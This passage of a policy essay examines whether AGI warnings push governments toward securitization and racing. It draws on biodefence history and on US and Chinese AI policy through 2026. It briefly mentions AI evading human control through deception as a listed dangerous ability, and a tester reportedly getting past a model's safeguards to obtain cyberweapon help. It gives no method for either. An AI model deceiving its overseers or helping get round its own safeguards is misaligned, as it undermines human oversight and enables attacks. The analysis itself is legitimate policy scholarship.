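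The government also tightened its rules on select agents, which are regulated pathogens and toxins. CDC's *About the Federal Select Agent Program* explains that, under a 2002 law, officials decide who may possess them, and where and how they may be used. The system is still in place, and 230 organisations had registered by 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The controls were strict, but Congress passed them as ordinary laws, and they slowed research.

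In August 2008, a few days after Bruce Ivins killed himself, the FBI announced that he had been the attacker. Ivins was a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland and had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. Prosecutors suggested that he had feared his vaccine project would fail, and noted that the attacks had revived it. If the FBI was right, someone inside the biodefence programme carried out the attacks, which then led the government to expand the programme.

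There are good reasons to doubt the FBI's conclusion. Ivins never stood trial. The bureau had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared and paid millions of dollars. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. Government auditors later criticised how the FBI had tested its genetic methods.

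Insiders are a danger whether or not Ivins was guilty. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) warned that the new laboratories could make an attack more likely by becoming a source of materials or training. A crash programme to defend a country against AI could create a similar risk by giving more people access to dangerous systems.

### Could other countries mistake defence for offence?

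Research on defending against a disease often looks the same from outside as research on using it as a weapon, which can create a security dilemma. The United States did little to reassure other governments. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. That September, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, in what officials said was defensive work.

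Russian officials have often claimed that the American programme is offensive. Zilinskas reports that under President Vladimir Putin they have repeated a story from the 1970s that the United States closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. In 2012 Putin wrote that future weapons would use new principles, including "genetic" ones. Some Russian commentators supported developing such weapons, arguing that the United States was already doing so.

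Such accusations are poor evidence of fear. The Soviet Union began accusing the United States of using biological weapons in 1949, and Soviet documents from 1953 show that officials knew the charges about the Korean War were false. A government that already wants such weapons may also use American biodefence as an excuse. No public record shows that a state began an offensive programme because of the American build-up, although a state could hide such a programme for a long time, as the Soviet Union did.

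### Warnings that reached an enemy

Some people worried at the time that dramatic warnings would give terrorists ideas. In 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how dangerous a small amount of anthrax could be. The biologist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who advised the government, criticised the performance and warned that exaggerating the power of biological weapons could inspire terrorists. Lederberg had reportedly advised Preston on *The Cobra Event*.

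A message found on a computer in Kabul after the American invasion in 2001 seemed to prove him right. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, wrote it to the group's military chief on April 15, 1999, about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the message. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, dangerous as these weapons were, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", since the enemy kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. Bostrom uses the term *attention hazard* for this kind of harm, which a warning can cause without revealing anything secret.

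The message is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that a public warning reached an adversary and influenced him. But according to Harmouch (2026), al-Qaeda had long wanted weapons of mass destruction, and its leader, Osama bin Laden, called acquiring them a religious duty. Al-Zawahiri may therefore have meant only that American fears had drawn his attention to one kind of weapon. He was also trying to persuade a colleague, and the enemy's fear was a good argument. The programme that followed had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and never produced a usable weapon.

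Soviet weapons scientists also learned from Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American biological weapons programme during the Second World War. In the late 1940s he published a technical study and then *Peace or Pestilence*, a book for the public on how to avoid biological warfare. Leitenberg found that the Soviet scientists benefited from both. But their programme was already about twenty years old, and Rosebury's technical information probably helped them more than his warning did.

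AGI warnings carry a smaller risk of this kind because China's government and companies already know about AGI, and a forecast does not explain how to build it. Warnings could still change how important they think AGI is, especially warnings that the winner would gain lasting military superiority.

### The dispute over flu research

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. NIH helped pay for both studies. Both scientists wanted to show that the virus might cause a human pandemic, which some experts doubted. Their experiments were a more convincing warning than a forecast, but they also created the kind of virus the scientists were warning about.

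In its first such request, an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Critics feared an accident or a terrorist attack, while supporters said health officials needed the information to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised papers, though six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's in full. Both papers appeared within months. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing, much as the American government had treated cryptography papers as exports.

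Leaving out the details would not have kept the main result secret. Fouchier had already described it at a conference, so other scientists knew the experiment was possible.

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu or two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. People often call this *gain-of-function* research, although the term also covers much harmless work. NIH halted about 20 projects and later let some of them resume. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. A Chinese laboratory had published similar flu research in 2013, but the United States did not speed up its own work in response.

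Gain-of-function research became much more political after the COVID-19 pandemic, because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, that had received American money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. He also suspended federal funding for it in the United States until officials wrote a stricter policy. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, some of which scientists considered harmless. Officials missed the order's four-month deadline for the new policy.

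Rivalry with China was part of the argument for these restrictions, yet the administration slowed American research as well. In AI, the same administration cited that rivalry as a reason to remove regulation. The policies probably differed because many people think AGI would give a country much power over others, while few think dangerous virus research would.

Meanwhile, people still support spending on defence. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that agencies want $53.5 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2029 for pandemics and other health emergencies, including biological attacks. They would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat.

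### Why some warnings led to restraint

The warnings that led to restraint came from Berg's group and from critics of the flu experiments. They were about accidents and misuse arising from particular experiments, which people could describe and stop. The government also paid for most of the work, so it could enforce a pause by withholding grants. People who warn that companies will lose control of AGI describe a similar danger, but private investors fund AI development, so the government would need a law or an agreement to stop it.

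The American warnings about terrorism led to a large expansion of biodefense. The people giving these warnings named enemies, and asking American scientists to stop their work could not have removed the danger. Governments often cannot prove that such an expansion is defensive. Proving it would be even harder with AGI, because a system that protected one country's computers could probably attack another's.

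The Soviet expansion comes closest to what critics of AGI warnings fear. The country was at peace, the technology was new, the claims about the rival were false, and the state responded with a huge secret programme. But Ovchinnikov had asked for that programme, just as Frisch and Peierls had asked for work on a bomb. No state in these cases began a race because scientists had asked for restraint.

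That should only somewhat reassure forecasters who want a pause. Berg could ask for restraint without anyone seeing his warning as an opportunity, because he never said that the first country to master recombinant DNA would dominate the others. Many forecasters do say this about AGI, often in the same document where they ask governments to slow down.

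## Have AGI warnings led the US government to take control of AI?

Since 2023, American officials have heard warnings that AGI could be catastrophic and that the first country to build it could dominate the others. In the same period, the government went from asking AI companies for test results to making one of them withdraw its best models. Officials usually gave reasons other than these warnings for what they did.

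### From the extinction statement to the Genesis Mission

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction on May 30, 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI five months later. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, but used this emergency power only to collect information. The reporting requirements probably did not slow AI development.

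The statement may have added to the pressure on Biden, but that pressure had begun earlier. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and the heads of four AI companies had already met Vice-President Kamala Harris at the White House on May 4. Biden's order included one of the forecasters' worries, evading human control through deception, in its list of dangerous abilities, but it did not depend on a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Fiction may also have played a part. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given the president more to worry about, much as *The Cobra Event* had impressed President Clinton.

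In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further and proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It asked Congress to fund multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority rating, which would put their orders ahead of almost everything else in the economy. The proposal comes closer than any other American document to the reasoning that critics of AGI warnings fear. The commissioners took AGI seriously, named China as the rival and proposed an exceptional measure to go faster.

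But the commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the programme. The commissioners also offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Jacob Helberg, who promoted the proposal in the press, was an adviser to the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI to the military. The proposal came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, which may have influenced it, but business interests could also explain it.

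President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read the paper by an earlier guest of Douthat's, Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

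Vance's response to *AI 2027* is the best public example of a senior official reading a prominent warning about AGI and worrying about a rival. But in February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, he had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He may have interpreted the scenario to fit views he already held.

The Trump administration's main policies in 2025 promoted AI and did little to control it. The AI Action Plan, published in July, contained more than 90 proposals, many of them about building data centres faster and selling American technology abroad. It justified a race in terms of economic and military leadership and did not predict when AGI would arrive. In December Trump signed an order to discourage state AI laws that conflicted with his preference for a "lighter-touch" approach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described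 it.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is an ordinary research programme, although it sounded more like a state takeover. The order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It directed the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to train AI models for research in fields such as energy and materials. The mission may speed up science, but the AI companies that joined as partners kept control of their own models.

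### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Trump administration first used its powers against an American AI company in a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the military using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Axios reported in February 2026 that defence officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the model on their terms.

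The Pentagon had issued two designations, each under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

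The designation was an exceptional way to treat an American company, but officials didn't have to believe in imminent AGI to want it. They wanted control over a product the military was already using. The designation probably had little effect on the speed of AI development, since Anthropic could still sell to everyone else. The appeals court's reasoning may matter more in the long run, because almost any AI company can alter its own models.

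### Mythos and the June orders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. The White House drafted an executive order partly in response, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). AI executives were invited to a signing in late May, but Trump abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). He signed a nearly identical order on June 2.

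Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the order, which sets out a process for reviewing models:

1. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test, how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
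4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary, and one clause says the order does not authorise any compulsory licence. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one by himself, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it. A large gap in the process, according to the same article, is that the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with the trusted partners. The government and a developer could therefore agree never to release it to the public.

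The threshold covers only hacking. A model that could do most AI research but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet it, though AGI forecasters would find that model far more alarming. The two abilities will probably arrive together, since both depend on programming, but officials acting on AGI forecasts would still have had good reason to test for automated research too.

Cameron saw the order as a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Just Security saw continuity, because Trump was again relying on his own discretion and on deals with powerful companies. Both views can be right, since Mythos gave officials a new reason to act and they used methods they already liked. The order asks agencies to design the process with AI developers and mentions no other group. Large companies may welcome an arrangement in which the state certifies them as trusted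 and newcomers struggle to qualify. Negotiators also reportedly cut the government's review from 90 days to 30, a concession to the companies.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and complained that competitors were developing autonomous military technology with little regard for human oversight. Agencies must buy the most advanced models from several companies and close the gap between the AI the public can use and the AI they can use themselves. They must also ensure that no company can switch off or significantly alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end their contracts with any company that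 repeatedly resists these policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year.

Rivalry was therefore a stated reason for going faster, but NSPM-11 speeds up the use of AI more than its development. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity with Biden's policy than change. Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, described a government working out how to live with a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

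Some provisions would still help a later president who wanted a state project. The directive requires agencies to plan secure government computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems" and to help willing companies vet their staff and guard their data centres. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes protecting models from foreign theft as one of the directive's main aims. This is the gradual, bureaucratic kind of securitization that the Paris School described, and it began without any declaration that AGI was near.

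### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its newer model Mythos 5, on June 9. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around the model's safeguards, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, spent the next day trying to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model.

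On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Public access to Fable returned on June 30, after 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

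David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and get help with a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. An unnamed official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

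Personal hostility may have contributed to the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had used no formal test or agreed threshold. But officials were reacting to a model that was already available to the public, and neither the official explanation nor the accusation of spite involves a forecast of AGI.

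Fear of China does not explain the order very well either. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but restricted access for people from allied countries too. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the move "baffling" because the same government was willing to relax controls on selling advanced chips to China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend computer networks, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. A government determined to win a race would not normally restrict one of its leading companies in this way.

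### Approval without a licensing law

OpenAI had good reason to cooperate after this. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release the model to everyone but changed the launch at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release on July 8. In early August it reportedly finished the review framework Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and argues that the system is voluntary in name only.

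Adam Conner, who wrote that article, later wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for Lawfare, a legal publication. It asks which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share them with foreign governments. Because Conner wrote both articles, they are not independent judgements, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the administration had created an involuntary approval system, and treated the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

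"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the companies behave, but the government's legal position is weaker than the phrase suggests. A company that released a model without approval would break no known rule. It would risk getting a letter like the one officials sent Anthropic, and no court had ruled on whether such a letter is lawful. A legal technology company sued over the June 12 order, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later.

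In the December article that disclosed the dispute over cryptography, VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several of them. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article does not name the models or explain what was wrong with them. The reviews are good evidence that the state has gained control over releases, but without those details it is hard to infer why the state wanted that control.

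Holding back a release also need not slow AI development. Apart from the NSA's request about cryptography, no public report describes the government stopping a company from using an unreleased model internally. The AI Futures Project expects AGI to come mainly through such internal use, as models help build their successors. The reviews could therefore delay products by weeks without delaying AGI. They might even widen the gap between what companies and security agencies know about AI and what everyone else knows.

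In public, the administration still favored light regulation. On September 29, Trump brought technology executives to the White House to sign a one-page accord, which he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it after an alarming series of safety failures. The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards, but they would police themselves. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

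That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name applies to everything the government used to call AI, and Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the government accepts the most dramatic forecasts. It does make officials' later statements harder to interpret, because someone who talks about winning the race to super intelligence may mean a machine that can outthink humanity or may just be using the required term for AI.

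### What powers does the government have?

No American law was written for taking control of advanced AI, so officials have to adapt others.

| Power | What officials can do with it | Main limit | Use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first and demand information | Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a company build something it does not sell | Biden's reporting rules; a reported threat against Anthropic |
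| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency | The law exempts "informational materials" | No known use to restrict access to a model |
| Export controls | Require a licence immediately, by confidential letter | Using a model remotely may not be an export | The June 12 order |
| Secrecy orders | Stop inventors from disclosing what is in a patent application | A company can avoid them by not applying for a patent | No known use on a leading model |
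| Procurement exclusion | Stop agencies and their contractors from using a supplier | The company can still sell to other customers | The Anthropic designations |

Export controls have proved the most powerful of these because they take effect within hours, but their legal basis is uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But a chatbot user receives answers, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it works. The Commerce Department has treated similar cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

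The department could reply that foreign companies copy American models through distillation, which means asking the models huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would be enough, because people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

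Weights themselves are much easier to control as exports. The Biden administration put them on the control list in its last days, and the Trump administration removed them in 2025. A rule on weights would not affect ordinary users, but it could keep foreign researchers from their own work. Requiring export licenses for weights might also raise the free-speech questions that arose over encryption code. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system.

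The Atomic Energy Act lets the government treat information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private person produced it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

None of these powers would let a president simply take over OpenAI or Anthropic. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Full nationalisation would therefore almost certainly need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fairly. In September OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic hoped to be valued at more than $2 trillion when it went public. At those prices the two companies would cost about $3.4 trillion, roughly three times what the United States spends on its military in a year.

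Even then, the government might not get the computing power and researchers it had paid for. Cloud companies own much of the computing power. Many of the researchers are foreign, and any of them could resign. The government could instead buy a minority stake, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel in 2025, or control companies through contracts and security rules. These options are cheaper and would attract less attention, so state control is more likely to come through them than through a seizure.

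### Should there be a single state-led project?

Supporters of a single project disagree about its purpose. Aschenbrenner wants to protect the secrets of superintelligence from China and preserve an American lead, while Ackerman wants to take a dangerous weapon away from a few rich men. Both could also argue that a single project would end the race between American companies.

Security is the best of these arguments, since a single guarded site with cleared staff would probably be harder to steal from than several companies with thousands of employees. But the government can provide much of this protection without owning anything, and NSPM-11 already directs it to offer some. A central project would also be a more valuable target, because a spy who got in would find everything in one place.

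The argument about racing is weaker. Merging the American companies would end the race between them but could intensify the race with China, which would find a secret national project hard to ignore. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considered these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and found them hard to predict. They tentatively opposed centralisation, mainly because it would give too much power to too few people. Katzke and Futerman also worried that whoever ran the project would have too much power.

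The events of 2026 make that worry more concrete. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of how officials could abuse secret rules, such as naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. But a California court found that the government had in fact punished Anthropic for its speech, and the same government would run the project. Supporters need to explain who would stop a president from using AGI against domestic opponents. They can't just appeal to democratic control if Congress and the courts cannot see what the project is doing.

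A government project might also be slow, because a takeover could drive away investors and researchers. People who want to slow AI down might see this as an advantage, but they would be taking a considerable risk, because a government that had spent trillions of dollars to get AGI first would be under great pressure to hurry.

### Were the obstacles to a takeover real?

In 2025 Leicht named several obstacles to a takeover, and the events since then provide a reasonable test of them.

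The obstacles to government ownership of AI companies remain strong. Private money is still plentiful, with OpenAI reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in September, and the companies have become more expensive to buy as their value has grown. But these obstacles did little to prevent the June 12 order, which required only a letter.

Free-market technologists partly held back government control. Trump postponed the first draft of the June order and kept the process officially voluntary, and industry scepticism helped to shorten the review. Yet Sacks, who had dismissed fears about AI as a "panic", defended the export controls ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing. Political allies can evidently oppose regulation in general and still accept a drastic measure against a company they distrust.

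Leicht had acknowledged that an external shock could overcome the obstacles, and Mythos was such a shock. It changed policy within two months, but the government did not take control of AI. Investors' reactions may have limited how far it went. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted to settle the Fable dispute quickly because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the new limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

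There is little evidence for Leicht's fear that talk of a takeover would make one seem inevitable. Companies did prepare for more government involvement, and days before the June 12 order Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. But Amodei also wanted outside testing and protection against political favouritism. The Commerce Department provided neither, and officials seem to have improvised.

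### Forecasts or capabilities?

| Measure | Main reason officials gave | Was it exceptional? | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Risks from powerful models | Partly: an emergency law, used to collect information | Little |
| Proposed AGI programme, 2024 | AGI and China | Yes, but Congress did not adopt it | None |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Economic and military competition | No | Faster development |
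| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Scientific leadership | No | Faster research using AI |
| Anthropic designations, 2026 | Control over a military supplier | Yes | Little |
| June 2 order | Hacking abilities | Partly: voluntary, with a secret threshold | Slower releases |
| NSPM-11 | Military advantage over rivals | Mostly not | Faster military use |
| June 12 order | A way around Fable's safeguards | Yes | Slower releases |
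| Unpublished framework and NSA reviews | Hacking abilities, as far as anyone knows | Yes, especially in their secrecy | Slower releases |
| September accord | Safety failures | No | Little |

Senior officials heard the warnings about AGI, but there is little evidence that they believed them. The commission believed them, and Vance took *AI 2027* seriously enough to read it. Krishnan and Sacks rejected such forecasts. Yet Sacks supported the June 12 order, which shows that a person can dismiss warnings of imminent AGI and still favour emergency control of an AI model.

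Fear of a rival is much better documented, appearing in the commission's proposal, Vance's interview, the Action Plan and NSPM-11. But American officials had feared China's AI plans since 2017, and only the commission clearly based its fear on AGI. In the measures that restricted AI most, China was a secondary concern or hardly appeared.

The US government took exceptional measures in 2026, but their timing suggests that AI capabilities were the cause. In the year after *AI 2027* appeared, the administration promoted AI and tried to remove regulations. Its one drastic act that year, the quarrel with Anthropic, was over a contract. Mythos arrived in April 2026, and by mid-June Trump had ordered a review process and the Commerce Department had shut down two models. The belief that AGI was near had already been popular in policy circles for years. The new development was a model that could find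 and exploit software flaws well enough to frighten the people responsible for computer security.

Earlier warnings may still have affected how officials responded, even though hacking abilities prompted them to act. Anthropic's founders had long worried about advanced AI, which helps to explain why the company tested Mythos for dangerous abilities and announced what it found. The government also already had a centre for testing models, in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily submitted models to it since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, which opposes compulsory review. The centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, when warnings about catastrophic AI had much more influence in the White House, so those warnings may have helped to create the means of control that officials later used.

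Critics of short timelines could also argue that officials have yet to show how they would respond if they became convinced that a company was months away from AGI. Hacking is a familiar danger, and the usual response is to delay the tool until defenders have fixed their systems. Officials might respond quite differently to imminent AGI, and NSPM-11 suggests that they would want the military to have it first. The government built its secret reviews, early access to new models and closer ties with the companies' security teams mainly to deal with hackers, but it could use them in a race for AGI.

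## Have China and other states answered by racing?

Up to early 2026 there was no public sign of a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, although China's government wants the country to lead the world in AI. Americans have talked since 2017 about an AI race between China and the United States.

The last step in the claim is that a state's emergency measures, or a rival's response to them, speed up AI development. The exceptional American measures of 2026 mostly delayed products. If they or the earlier chip controls led to a race, it would probably be because of how other states responded.

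### What China plans and pays for

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the country's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, in August 2025. It aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer reports that the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but promises only to "explore development paths" for it.

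In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to developing general AI and preventing its risks. Foreigners may misread this, because the Chinese term that people translate as AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less dramatic. The Politburo may have been thinking of systems like ChatGPT, not of a machine that could do nearly all human work.

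China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who think of AI this way have less reason to care about being first, since a country benefits from electricity by using it widely, whoever invented it.

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a contest between nations. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and urged the country to master advanced chips and basic software. But he also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the passages Abiri quotes from the two speeches don't include a goal of reaching AGI first.

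The Chinese state is spending a lot on AI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing over five years, one of the Chinese measures that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites. But the money is for the whole AI industry, and much of it would go to businesses that have nothing to do with AGI.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing and AI over three years. Most of its competitors have far less to spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft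 alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

### How China made AI a security matter

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's long-standing anxieties about falling behind in technology made this easier, as did the Communist Party's concern for its own survival and growing competition with other great powers.

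In the Copenhagen School's terms, the state made the securitizing move, and its audience was the people it needed to carry out its plans. With AGI warnings, the state is usually the audience, and forecasters try to persuade it. Zeng's article also predates ChatGPT and the fashion for short timelines, so neither could have caused what it describes. Zeng thought the policy might backfire, because an inward-looking, nationalistic approach could damage the industry China was trying to build.

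According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, ChatGPT's success then made Chinese officials fear both losing ground to the United States and losing control of what people in China read. They responded by regulating chatbots and promoting China's own. When DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Americans were alarmed in turn. This is a security dilemma, but a product rather than a forecast set off each round of alarm.

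China relaxed some rules in response to competition. In July 2023 regulators dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance, and Abiri argues that China, like the United States, was giving up regulation to get ahead. But companies still had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". The rules mostly governed the content of chatbots' answers, so relaxing them is weak evidence that China was taking risks to reach AGI.

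Chinese military thinking about AI does not look like a race for dominance either. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, finds considerable admiration for American leadership and more interest in catching up than in overtaking. Catching up can still cause a race if the leader speeds up to stay ahead.

### How China received American policy

Chinese officials complained most openly about American efforts to hold back China's technology. In July 2023, nine months after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

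AGI warnings have most plausibly affected China through these controls. Fear that China would reach AGI first helped produce the controls, which gave China a stronger reason to make its own chips. A forecast made in California could therefore have influenced Chinese policy even if no one in the Chinese government believed it.

It is much less clear that the controls sped up China's AI development. Phenomenal World (2025) judges that they were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But Chinese companies have had fewer chips for training models. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on ever-larger models. The controls may therefore partly explain China's focus on practical uses, which could change if China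 gets enough chips.

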